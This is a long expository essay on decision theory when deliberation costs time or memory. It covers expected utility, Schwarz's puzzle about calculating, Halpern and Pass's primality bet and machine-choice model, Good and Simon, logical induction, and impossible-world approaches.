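# Decision theory when the time and memory spent deciding affect the payoff

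## What changes when deciding has a price?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts when it does not know what each act will bring. In the standard theory, every act has a score, and the agent should take the act with the highest one. The score does not depend on whether the agent found the act in a second or after a year of calculation. This simplification is harmless for many choices, but it fails when thinking uses up something the agent would rather keep. For example, a doctor who waits an hour for a better diagnosis may then have a sicker patient. Such problems require judging the decision procedure, which is the method that takes a description of a problem and returns an act, using some amount of time and memory.

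### Expected utility

The score is called expected utility, and it has a few ingredients. Acts are the things the agent can do. States are facts outside the agent's control that affect the result, and each has a probability. An outcome is what a given act leads to in a given state, and its utility is a number for how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by the probabilities:

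EU(act) = sum over states of P(state) × u(act, state)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which is worth 5 to her whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

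The rule ranks the two acts. It does not require her to do the sums first, a point that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, turns into a puzzle. Suppose the sums take her ten minutes, and ten minutes of daylight are worth 2 units to her. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 if she grabs it on the way out and 3 if she grabs it after calculating. Leaving it behind without a thought is worth 4. So the worse act, chosen at once, beats the better act reached by calculation. (Best of all is to grab the umbrella without doing the sums, which is not much use as advice to someone who needs the sums to find that out.)

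### The primality bet

The recurring example in this literature comes from *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011). An agent is given a whole number n and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. The agent has no computer, since fast primality tests would make the bet easy.

The usual method compares the expected utilities of three acts: saying "prime", saying "not prime" and passing. Arithmetic settles whether n is prime, and the rules of probability assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, so an agent who obeys those rules already knows the answer. Most formal models of decision making rely on this assumption, known as logical omniscience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Under it, the right answer has an expected utility of 1,000,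 the wrong answer −1,000 and passing 1. The agent should therefore give the right answer, however long n is.

Suppose the agent is a person with pencil and paper, and the number is just under 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. To prove by trial division that such a number is prime, he has to divide it by every prime up to its square root, which is about 82,000 divisions. At a minute each, they would take about 1,370 hours, or 34 working weeks. Winning pays $999 more than passing, which comes to 73 cents an hour. Most people would pass, and that does not seem to be a mistake.

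Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern expected utility theory, illustrated the difficulty in 1967 with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to a paradox, but could not prove it.

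The stakes in the $1,000 version are a little awkward, though, because the agent can also guess. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth 2,000p − 1,000 dollars, which is more than $1 when p is above 0.5005. Fewer than 4% of the numbers below 2^40 are prime, so if someone drew n at random from that range, saying "not prime" without looking at it would be worth about $925. Halpern and Pass note that always answering "not prime" does very well on random numbers, and that the bet becomes hard when the agent thinks primes and non-primes equally likely.

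*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives a later, cleaner version in which a right answer wins only $2, a wrong one still costs $1,000, and playing safe still earns $1. A guess is now worth making only with more than 99.9% confidence, and computing can gain the agent at most a dollar over playing safe. As n gets longer, the cost of finding the answer must eventually exceed that dollar.

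### One act, two payoffs

With these smaller stakes, the effect of a price on computing is easy to work out. Suppose n is an odd number just under 2^40 that the agent considers equally likely to be prime or composite, and each division costs a fixed amount. Here are three procedures the agent might follow, with their approximate expected payoffs.

| Procedure | Divisions free | 1 cent each | 10 cents each |
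|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Divide by the ten primes from 3 to 31, stopping with "not prime" if one goes in exactly; otherwise pass | $1.37 | $1.30 | $0.65 |
| Divide by every prime up to the square root, then answer | $2.00 | a loss of over $400 | a loss of over $4,000 |

The short test does well because about three-quarters of odd non-primes of this size have a factor no larger than 31. When divisions are free, the full test is best, as the standard theory predicts. At one cent per division, the short test is the best of the three. At ten cents, the agent does better to pass without running the short test.

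When deciding costs money, the same act in the same state of the world can have different payoffs. An agent who passes at once has a dollar, while an agent who tries ten primes at a cent each, finds no factor and then passes has 90 cents. A table with one entry for each act and state cannot record both payoffs. The short test is not in the list of acts either, because it returns "not prime" for some numbers and "pass" for others. It is a procedure, and the agent has to compare it with other procedures.

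Halpern and Pass make this change in their formal model, where the agent chooses a machine instead of an act. The agent may then prefer the faster of two machines that give identical outputs, or a fast machine whose answers are worse. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) say that a sensible player of the bet might choose a "quick-and-dirty" test that is usually right, and pass if the test doesn't finish fairly quickly.

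### Ways of charging for thought

A fixed price per division is only one possibility. The price of deciding can enter a problem in several ways:

- A time cost subtracts a set amount from the payoff for each unit of running time, as in the table above.
- A known deadline makes an act worthless if it comes too late. One formal version of the bet in Halpern and Pass gives a right answer 10 units within 2^20 steps of computing and 0 after that.
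- An uncertain deadline works the same way, except that the agent has only probabilities for when it will fall.
- Discounting by computation time multiplies the payoff by a factor below 1 for every step. With a factor of 0.99, a hundred steps leave about 37% of the prize.
- A charge for memory makes the payoff depend on how much the procedure has to store. The economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced a version in 1986, in which players choose simple machines and pay for the number of internal states.

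An agent's best use of time depends on how time affects the payoff. If each step of deliberation subtracts from the payoff, a step is worthwhile only if it is expected to improve the decision by more than it subtracts. With a known deadline, steps taken before the deadline don't reduce the payoff, so the agent may as well use them all. Discounting reduces a large prize by more than a small one. It also makes losses smaller, since a loss is multiplied by a factor such as 0.99, so an agent who is sure to lose benefits from delaying.

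Limiting computation is different from charging for it. Halpern and colleagues trace two lines of research in game theory, one from Rubinstein, who charged players for complexity, and another from Abraham Neyman, who in 1985 capped what players could compute but charged nothing for computation within the cap. Outside such models, the agent often does not know the exact cost of deciding. In 1987, Eric Horvitz was working on computer systems to help physicians with diagnosis. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, he pointed out that the cost of delaying an action varies with the stakes and urgency of the case, and is usually uncertain.

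### Not the same as missing evidence

This problem differs from ordinary uncertainty. The walker doesn't know whether it will rain, and no amount of thought will tell her, because she lacks a fact about the world. Expected utility theory handles that kind of ignorance well. The player of the primality bet has all the information he needs in the number on the page, but he has to work out the answer.

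The cost of deciding also differs from the cost of gathering evidence, for which decision theory has a standard treatment. The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning it, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. Halpern and Pass give the example of an investor who can buy a bond worth 1 whatever happens, or a stock worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 with probability 1/3. The stock has an expected utility of 2/3, so without further information she buys the bond. If she could learn the true state first, she would buy the stock when it was going to do well and the bond otherwise, for an expected utility of 7/3. She should therefore pay up to 7/3 − 1 = 4/3 for the information.

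This calculation fails in their next example. A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination is 40 binary digits long. By the standard calculation, an agent should pay nothing to be told the first 20 digits, because they don't change the probability of any candidate for the secret number. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from 2^40 to 2^20. At one try per second, trying them all would take about 12 days instead of 35,000 years, so the digits are worth paying for.

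The safe's combination is a fact about the world that somebody could find out, so the safe is not a pure case. Savage's digit of π is a purer one, because the agent could buy a faster method of computing, or a faster machine, without learning anything about the world. In both cases the benefit shows up only if the theory counts the work of getting from what the agent knows to what it does.

### Good and Simon

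The idea of counting that work goes back to a lecture that the British statistician I. J. Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society on 22 September 1951 and published the next year as *Rational Decisions* (reprinted in 1992). Good accepted maximizing expected utility as the ordinary principle of rationality, but observed that its rules take time and effort to apply. He concluded that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred", a phrase that Halpern and Pass quote.

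Two decades later, Good (1971) called the improved principle "Type II rationality". His half-joking letter *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* classifies statisticians by eleven features, lists Type II rationality first, and defines it as the recommendation "to maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing". Type I rationality is the ordinary principle, which ignores that cost.

Herbert Simon came to the subject by studying how real people and organisations behave. One of his examples was chess. To play perfectly by the textbook method of game theory, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and Simon wanted to know how people manage to play without doing so. His best-known answer, from the 1950s, is satisficing, in which the agent searches through the options and takes the first one that meets a preset threshold, called the aspiration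 level. For example, someone selling a house might take the first offer above $300,000.

Satisficing saves effort, but it doesn't specify where to set the threshold. A seller who wanted the most money after costs would have to estimate what another week of waiting was likely to bring in and what it would cost. Simon framed the problem this way in 1976, as finding the "least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs". The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian quote this line beside Good's definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* and criticize both.

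Russell and Subramanian read Good and Simon as wanting the agent to find the best course of deliberation for a single decision. In chess, with a time limit for each move, that would mean examining exactly those lines of play that lead to the best choice before time runs out. But working out which lines those are may be harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian therefore look instead for the best program the agent's machine could run, a standard they call bounded optimality. This moves the hard calculation from the agent to its designer. An agent with no designer to do its thinking beforehand still has to decide whether to calculate, and that decision also takes time.

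## Can it be rational to calculate at all if calculating costs something?

In the umbrella example, the walker's best option was to grab the umbrella without first calculating that she should. Schwarz argues that every case is like this. If an agent follows expected utility theory and calculating in itself lowers her payoff, however slightly, then calculating expected utilities is never her best option. The argument is short and its conclusion is hard to believe, so we will go through the premises one at a time.

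### Left, Right and Calculate

A traveller at a fork can go Left, go Right, or Calculate, which means working out the expected utility of each road and then taking the better one. The world is either Bright or Dark, and she gives each a probability of 1/2. (Schwarz uses letters for the payoffs. The numbers here are only an illustration.)

| | If Bright | If Dark | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
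| Left | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Right | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Schwarz makes three assumptions about Calculate:

1. It is an option in its own right, alongside Left and Right, and it always ends with the traveller taking one of the two roads.
2. Each outcome is slightly worse if she reaches it by calculating. Say the cost is 1, so that going Left in a Bright world pays 9 after a calculation instead of 10.
3. The result of the calculation is probabilistically independent of the state of the world. Learning that the sums favour Left would not make her think a Bright world any more likely.

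Let q be the probability that the sums favour Left. Because of the third assumption, going Left after calculating is still a half-and-half gamble on Bright and Dark, so it has an expected utility of 6 − 1 = 5. Going Right after calculating has 4 − 1 = 3. Therefore:

EU(Calculate) = q × 5 + (1 − q) × 3

If the traveller knows that the sums will favour Left, q is 1 and Calculate is worth 5. If she thinks each result equally likely, Calculate is worth 4. Going straight Left is worth 6, which is better in both cases. The same holds for any other numbers, because the value of Calculate is a weighted average of the values of Left and Right, minus a penalty for calculating, and a weighted average can't exceed the larger value. Even without the penalty, Calculate could at best tie with Left.

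### Testing the premises

The second assumption is hard to dispute. It would fail for a traveller who enjoys arithmetic or wins a prize for doing it, but calculating doesn't leave her worse off, so the question doesn't arise.

Independence also seems to hold in the traveller's case. Schwarz thinks exceptions must be highly unusual, since the result depends only on the traveller's own probabilities and utilities, which are the same whether the world is Bright or Dark. But independence fails for other kinds of calculation. In the primality bet, suppose a player thinks n is equally likely to be prime or composite. Trial division gives the answer "prime" exactly when n is prime, so the probability of both together is 1/2, whereas independence would make it 1/4. With the $2 prize, dividing first and then answering is worth $2 minus the cost of the divisions, while passing is worth $1, so dividing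 is better whenever it costs less than $1. However, a logically omniscient player can't be in this position, because she already knows whether n is prime.

That leaves the first assumption, that Calculate belongs on the same list as Left and Right. One could reply that Calculate is a way of choosing between Left and Right rather than a third act. It would then have to be compared with other ways of choosing, such as trusting one's instincts or taking the road with the better worst case. The worst-case rule picks Right, which is worth 4. Trusting instincts that favour each road half the time is worth 5. Calculating is worth 6 minus its cost, so it beats both if it costs less than 1.

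Schwarz doubts this reply. It assumes that nobody can go Left without first choosing a process, and he sees no good reason to believe that, especially since choosing a process would then seem to require another process. A person at a real fork can go left, go right, or sit down and calculate, and all three seem to be genuine options. In a comment under his post, he suggests that Halpern and Pass's approach, in which the agent chooses a machine, is a version of the same reply, and notes that it needs probabilities for impossible worlds.

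"Go Left without thinking" is also a process, and it takes very little computation. Once it is on the list, it is worth 6, so Calculate loses again. Calculate can win only if the traveller doesn't know that this process is the good one, even though that follows from the probabilities and payoffs she has.

### What an ideal agent already knows

Schwarz's other response is that a logically omniscient traveller could not have that ignorance. She knows her probabilities and her payoffs, and she knows that Calculate leads to whichever road has the higher expected utility. Together these imply that Calculate leads to Left. Being logically omniscient, she is already certain of that, so q has to be 1 and she could never have thought each result equally likely. As Schwarz puts it, perfect Bayesians (agents whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and who revise them by the standard rule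 when evidence comes in) "never calculate anything, because they already know the result".

If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. This modest-looking rule leads to logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, A implies B when A cannot be true while B is false, so if the claim about π is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

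Omniscience can also lead to contradiction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent with two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. No agent facing this choice can both know every consequence of its own program and always take the better option. If it chooses the first option, the second is worth 1, so it should have chosen the second. If it chooses the second, that option is worth 0, so it should have chosen the first.

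### Free evidence

Standard theory does not have this problem with evidence, as the example of the investor with the stock and the bond showed. If the traveller can look at a signpost to learn whether the world is Bright or Dark, she will go Left in a Bright world for 10 and Right in a Dark one for 5. Looking first is worth 7.5 on average, against 6 for going Left at once, so she should look if doing so reduces her payoff by less than 1.5.

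This is an instance of a theorem that Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. For each act j and each possible observation k, let f(j, k) be the probability of k times the expected utility of j once the agent has observed k. Then compare two quantities:

- Choosing at once: max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]
- Observing, then choosing: sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)]

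Before subtracting the cost of observing, the expected payoff of choosing after an observation is never smaller than that of choosing without it, because an agent who has made the observation can still do whatever she would have done otherwise. It is larger unless a single act is best whatever she observes. At the fork, Left contributes 5 to the expected payoff in the Bright case and 1 in the Dark case, while Right contributes 1.5 and 2.5. The best single act is Left, which gives 5 + 1 = 6. Choosing Left in the Bright case and Right in the Dark case gives 5 + 2.5 = 7.5.

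Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Savage proved one in 1954.

Good's theorem covers only observations with negligible cost, and "cost" has to include every side effect of finding out. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first learn who the villain is. She would rather not, since knowing would spoil the novel. In another example, a reliable predictor has put more money on the table if she expected the agent not to look out of the window. Looking has no cost in the ordinary sense, but it is evidence that there is less money on the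 table.

On this view, calculating is worthless to a perfect Bayesian because it is an observation with only one possible result. By contrast, the signpost could point either way, and the traveller would take the road it indicated, so the independence in Schwarz's third assumption would fail.

### An agent who has not done the sum

Suppose the traveller has the table of payoffs but hasn't calculated either road's expected utility. She has heard that one road's is 6 and the other's is 4, and she thinks each road is equally likely to be the better one. Choosing blindly has an expected utility of 5. Calculating takes her to the better road, so it is worth 6 minus the utility she loses by calculating. She should calculate whenever that loss is below 1.

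A hunch would lower that limit. If she is 90% sure that Left is the better road, taking it at once has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8, so calculating is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.2.

Calculating, which lowers the payoff by 1, is now worth 5, whereas Schwarz's formula gave 4 for a traveller who thought both results equally likely. The values differ because the formula kept Left at 6 and Right at 4 even if the calculation favoured Right. This amounts to assuming that she is unsure what the calculation will find and is also likely to be misled by it. But for a traveller who hasn't done the sum, the calculation favours Left exactly when Left is better, just as trial division returns "prime" exactly when n is prime.

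This description of people who do sums seems right, but it isn't yet a theory. The figures 5 and 6 are expected utilities based on probabilities for the result of a multiplication. Schwarz points out that an agent who has such probabilities is incoherent by the usual standard, and that it is then unclear whether she should still maximize expected utility. He concludes that we need a good model of agents like her before we can say when she should calculate.

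### Worlds nobody has ruled out

The usual argument against such probabilities, the Dutch book argument, is that beliefs are irrational if they commit a person to bets that are bound to lose. Someone who gives a false arithmetical statement a probability of 1/2 will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and she is certain to lose that money.

Ian Hacking answered this in 1967 in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, which took up Savage's problem about the digit of π. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, explains Hacking's point in terms of possible worlds. The bet loses in every logically possible world, but the bettor hasn't worked out which worlds those are, so she can't see that it must lose. On Hacking's view, the relevant worlds are the personally possible ones, meaning those she hasn't yet ruled out by experience,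 reasoning or any other means. An act is irrational if some alternative is better in all of these personally possible worlds.

Pettigrew describes a first-year logic student who has just learned to draw truth tables and has to check Peirce's law, a formula whose table has four rows. The formula is a logical truth, so standard theory requires the student to be certain of it before drawing the first row. But it seems reasonable for the student to start out unsure and grow more confident as each row comes out true.

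Pettigrew then treats learning a logical fact like learning an empirical one, since both remove worlds from the set of personal possibilities. He can therefore apply Good's theorem to reasoning to say when logical ignorance is irrational. He still requires omniscience of ideal agents, who have no limits on computing or storage and lose nothing by thinking. The traveller at the fork fits this account well. She has two personal possibilities, one in which the sums favour Left and one in which they favour Right, and calculating removes one of them. She has to weigh what she would gain by calculating against what she would lose.

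Hacking's account doesn't provide the 50–50 split. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it relaxes the laws of probability until the agent has proved the relevant implication, but leaves open what her probabilities should be before that. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, adds that probabilities worked out under a time limit can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation too. The traveller might find it harder to make her guess about the sum fit all her other beliefs about arithmetic than to do the sum.

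### Preferences that go in a circle

The axioms behind expected utility are also harder to defend when computation reduces the payoff. One of them is transitivity, which says that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A 2018 post in DRMacIver's Notebook, the blog of the programmer David MacIver, describes a sensible agent who violates it.

The example uses a satisfiability problem, which consists of a formula with many yes-or-no variables and the question whether any setting of them makes the formula true. Checking one proposed setting is quick, but finding one that works may take an enormous amount of time. Let checking cost 1 cent and solving the whole problem $50, and consider these options:

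- A pays $100 for certain.
- B pays $102 if a particular setting, written on the ticket, makes the formula true.
- C pays $103 if any setting does.

Suppose that the setting on the ticket works, but the agent doesn't know this yet. She takes C over B because C pays more in every case where B pays anything. She takes B over A after spending a cent to check the setting and finding that it works. She takes A over C because there she has no setting to check, and solving the problem would cost $50 to gain $3. Her preferences therefore form a cycle.

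(This assumes that she won't just gamble on C. If she were more than about 97% sure that the formula had a solution, C would be worth more than $100 without any checking, and the circle would break.)

If she can choose among all three, she checks the setting on B's ticket, learns that the formula has a solution, and takes C. If B is not available, she takes A instead, even though she wouldn't have taken B. Classical theory also forbids this switch.

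She isn't necessarily irrational, because B's ticket carries a hint and she makes some of her choices with the hint and some without it. A swindler couldn't exploit her cycle of preferences for long either. Starting with A, she would pay a little to swap it for B and a little more to swap B for C, but by then she would know that the formula had a solution and would refuse to go back to A. Her preferences can be consistent at any one stage of her knowledge, but she can't have a single ranking that holds regardless of which options are on offer. The classical axioms assume such a ranking because a hint about mathematics makes no difference to a logically omniscient agent.

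### Learning what to expect from unfinished sums

The more recent theories have a more modest goal. They address what an agent should learn from a long series of calculations, rather than what she should believe about a single unfinished one.

*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and a probability of 50% means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share at 50 cents. A slow process produces proofs, which settle some of the sentences. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input) can make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount. This weakens the ban on Dutch books, since a bookie may still profit from knowing a theorem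 that she doesn't, but he can't keep doing so forever by an efficient method.

The digits of π show how the condition works. Suppose a share pays $1 if the nth digit is a 7, and the reasoner keeps pricing such shares at 5 cents for ever larger n. A trader could keep buying them and make about 5 cents a share on average, since about a tenth of the digits seem to be 7s. If the price stayed at 15 cents, he could profit by selling instead. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, long before anyone can compute the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure can meet the condition, and that its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit.

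That partly justifies the traveller's 50–50 split, if she has met many similar forks and sees no pattern in which road is better, but it doesn't settle whether she should calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their method is "not a decision-making algorithm", because it doesn't choose what to think about, and that it uses its resources inefficiently. They list 17 things one might want from a theory of this kind and claim that their method achieves the first twelve. One of the remaining five, which they trace to Savage, is that the reasoner should spend only as much effort on a question as the decision calls for. *ARCHES* notes that the theory also gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

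Oesterheld and colleagues deal with choices directly, such as the choice between a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π and a certain payoff of 0.6. Standard theory requires computing the digit, which is hopeless. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6. They want a theory that makes this the rational choice, but they don't think any theory can tell an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Their theory concerns an agent who faces an endless series of decisions and, in each one, picks an option and estimates its reward.

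The agent has a set of hypotheses to consider, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within a certain time. Each one recommends an option and attaches a figure for the reward, which they call its promise. The agent has to satisfy two conditions:

- Her estimates must not exceed her actual rewards on average, in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must have tested it by following its recommendations, and its total shortfall on those tests must grow without limit.

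Suppose that she repeatedly chooses between a remote digit of π and a sure amount x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and predicts a reward of exactly x. The reward never falls short of this prediction, so she can't go on rejecting the hypothesis, and her estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and predicts slightly less than 1/2. If she can't predict the digits, the rewards from testing this hypothesis will average 1/2, which is more than it predicts, so her estimates must also rise to at least about 1/2. Her estimates can't exceed her rewards on average, so she has to earn at least the larger of x and 1/2. She can do that only by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure amount when x is above 1/2, apart from a vanishing share of mistakes.

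Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Hypotheses that bid too much run out of money. Running the auction takes slightly more computing time than the hypotheses are allowed, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some excess is unavoidable.

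The result also applies to the fork if the traveller meets it over and over. Suppose that each time one road gives a reward of 6 and the other 4, with no easy way to tell which is which, and that Calculate gives 5.5 after subtracting the effort of calculating. (The theory puts rewards between 0 and 1, so these numbers would be divided by ten.) The hypothesis that recommends Calculate and promises 5.5 is always right, so in the long run she must average at least 5.5, which is more than she would get by choosing blindly. She learns that calculating is worthwhile without having to work this out beforehand. However, the theory doesn't constrain what she does on her first visit, and it doesn't count the time she spends running the auction.

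## How is the cost of computing written into a decision problem?

The auction suits an agent who faces the fork many times. For a single decision, Halpern and Pass model the agent as choosing a machine instead of an act. She still maximizes expected utility, but to do so she needs probabilities for how long each machine will run and whether its answer will be right.

### The parts of the model

The machines are Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) uses a version with three tapes: one for the input, one for rough work and one for the output. The machine has a finite number of internal states and is in one of them at each step. It reads one symbol from the input tape and one from the work tape, and a fixed table of rules then determines what it writes, which way it moves along each tape and which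 state it enters next. It stops when it enters a halting state. Anything an ordinary program can compute, some Turing machine can compute too, and its running time can be defined exactly as the number of steps it takes.

A computational decision problem has eight parts, (S, T, A, Pr, ℳ, C, O, u):

- S is the set of states, which cover everything the agent is unsure about.
- T is the set of types. A type is the information the agent starts with, and it serves as the machine's input. In the primality bet, it is the number n.
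- A is the set of acts.
- Pr gives a probability to each pair of a state and a type.
- ℳ is the set of machines the agent can choose from.
- C is the complexity function. C(M, s, t) is a whole number for how much work machine M does on input t in state s.
- O is the output function. O(M, s, t) is the act that M returns on input t in state s.
- u is the utility function. It depends on the state, the input, the act and the complexity.

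The expected utility of a machine M is then:

EU(M) = sum over s and t of Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

For each pair of state and input, the agent finds the act that M returns and the complexity of the run, looks up the utility of that combination, and weights it by the pair's probability. If complexity made no difference to utility, this would be the ordinary expected utility formula, and choosing a machine would just be an indirect way of choosing acts.

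The complexity number can represent running time, memory, the number of internal states, or even the difficulty of thinking of the machine. The modeller can let it affect utility in any way, so all the earlier ways of including the cost of computing fit. If c is the running time, a time cost gives a utility of payoff − price × c, discounting gives payoff × 0.99^c, and an uncertain deadline becomes part of the state.

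### The primality bet with numbers

In the formal version of the bet, the input is a whole number below 2^40, and the acts are "prime", "not prime" and "pass". The complexity c is 0 if the machine finishes within 2^20 steps (about a million) and 10 otherwise. A right answer is worth 10 − c and passing is worth 1 − c. Halpern and Pass don't state the payoff of a wrong answer, so we assume it is −10 − c.

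Suppose that n is 4,294,967,297, or 2^32 + 1, which Pierre de Fermat believed was prime. Our agent gives a probability of 1/2 that it is. She has a machine M that she trusts to answer correctly, but she thinks it has only a 2/3 probability of finishing in time, whether or not n is prime.

| State | Probability | Run M | Say "prime" at once | Pass at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n is prime, M finishes in time | 1/3 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
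| n is prime, M is late | 1/6 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| n is not prime, M finishes in time | 1/3 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| n is not prime, M is late | 1/6 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| Expected utility | | 6.67 | 0 | 1 |

Running M is the best of these three, but a fourth machine does slightly better. It runs M with a timer and passes just before the limit if M hasn't finished. It therefore earns 1 instead of 0 in the two late states, for an expected utility of 7.

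### Impossible states

In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 4,294,967,297 is 641 × 6,700,417. The number could never have been prime, so the first two rows of the table are impossible. Whether M finishes within 2^20 steps on this input is also a mathematical fact, so one of the remaining two rows is impossible too. If the agent left out these three contradictory states, she would have a single row, and her best choice would be a machine that prints "not prime" without looking at the number.

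Halpern and Pass therefore keep the impossible states in the model. The idea comes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who used the phrase "impossible possible worlds" for situations that logic excludes but that a person may still consider possible. In one formal treatment, *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an impossible world comes with a list of the sentences that count as true in it, and the list need not obey the usual laws of logic. For the primality bet, Halpern and colleagues add a function Prime(s, t), which equals 1 if t counts as prime in state s. The functions O and C also depend on the state, so that the agent can be mistaken about what a machine will print and how long it will take.

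Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, shows why a theory with states can't easily avoid including logically impossible ones. Suppose someone offers you $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1 and otherwise holds $200. If the box does hold $200, it holds $200 in every logically consistent state, so a model with only those states can't account for a cautious person who takes the $100. To represent her doubt, the model needs a logically inconsistent state in which the digit is a 1.

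But adding such states creates three problems, according to Lipman. First, it gives the agent far more to think about. By his count, an agent who may bet on any of the first 10,000 digits needs at least 100,000 states, although only one is truly possible. Second, some of the new states are very strange, such as one in which 200 × 1 is not 200. Third, the theory requires sensible preferences given any information, including contradictory information. It is hard to say what someone should prefer on learning that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A.

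Lipman avoids these difficulties by working backwards from what the agent chooses. If she takes the $100, she must consider an empty box possible, so the description of her beliefs includes a state in which the box is empty. An economist can use this method to describe her behaviour but not to advise her, because it starts from choices she has already made. Halpern and Pass can't use Lipman's method because they work in the other direction, from states and probabilities to the best machine. In the full version of the bet, a complete state would have to specify whether each number below 2^40 is prime and how every machine runs on that number. The agent can cope only because a coarse description, like the four rows above, is often enough.

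Impossible states do give a simple account of learning by reasoning. *Impossible states at work* (Cozic, 2005) describes an agent who is more confident that it is sunny than that it is sunny or windy. She has four ordinary states, one for each combination of sun and wind, each with probability 1/8. The remaining 1/2 is on an impossible state in which "it is sunny" is true and "it is sunny or windy" is false. Her probability is 3/4 for sun and 3/8 for sun or wind. When she realizes that the first statement implies the second, she rules out the impossible state and rescales the rest. Sun then has probability 1/2, and sun or wind has 3/4, as logic requires. Pettigrew's logic student learned from her truth table in much the same way.

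### Who pays for the beliefs?

In the table for 4,294,967,297, M's running time lowered the agent's payoff, but the work of estimating that M would finish in time with probability 2/3 did not. Neither did the sums she used to compare the machines. Halpern and Pass assume that agents can assign probabilities to events such as a machine halting within 10,000 steps, but they acknowledge that calculating these probabilities "itself involves computation". In *Algorithmic Rationality*, they also leave the work of finding the best machine out of players' payoffs. They defend this for players with enough experience, or enough theory, to understand how the machines behave.

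That defence is reasonable for a programmer choosing between two well-known sorting methods. It is weaker for someone facing a new kind of problem, where the cost of thinking matters most. One remedy Halpern and Pass suggest is to have the machines compute probabilities and utilities as well as acts. An agent might start with a set of possible probabilities and narrow it as she computes. If she had to choose while several remained, she would need a rule, such as taking the act with the best worst-case expected utility. But to choose among these larger machines, she would again need beliefs about them. In their work on sequential problems, Halpern and Pass say that it is not yet clear how to account for the cost of forming beliefs.

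The charge for computing could be large. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies agents who know exactly how a signal arises but still have to work out what it means. To illustrate the central difficulty, suppose there is a lamp at the traveller's fork, where Left yields 10 in a Bright world and 2 in a Dark one, and Right yields 3 and 5. In a Bright world, the lamp's circuit sets the variables of one logical formula at random and lights the lamp if the formula comes out true. In a Dark world, it does the same with a second formula. The traveller knows both formulas and sees that the lamp is lit. If only the first formula has a solution, the world must be Bright, and if only the second has one, it must be Dark. To find out which, she has to solve a satisfiability problem, even though there are just two states, two roads and two possible signals.

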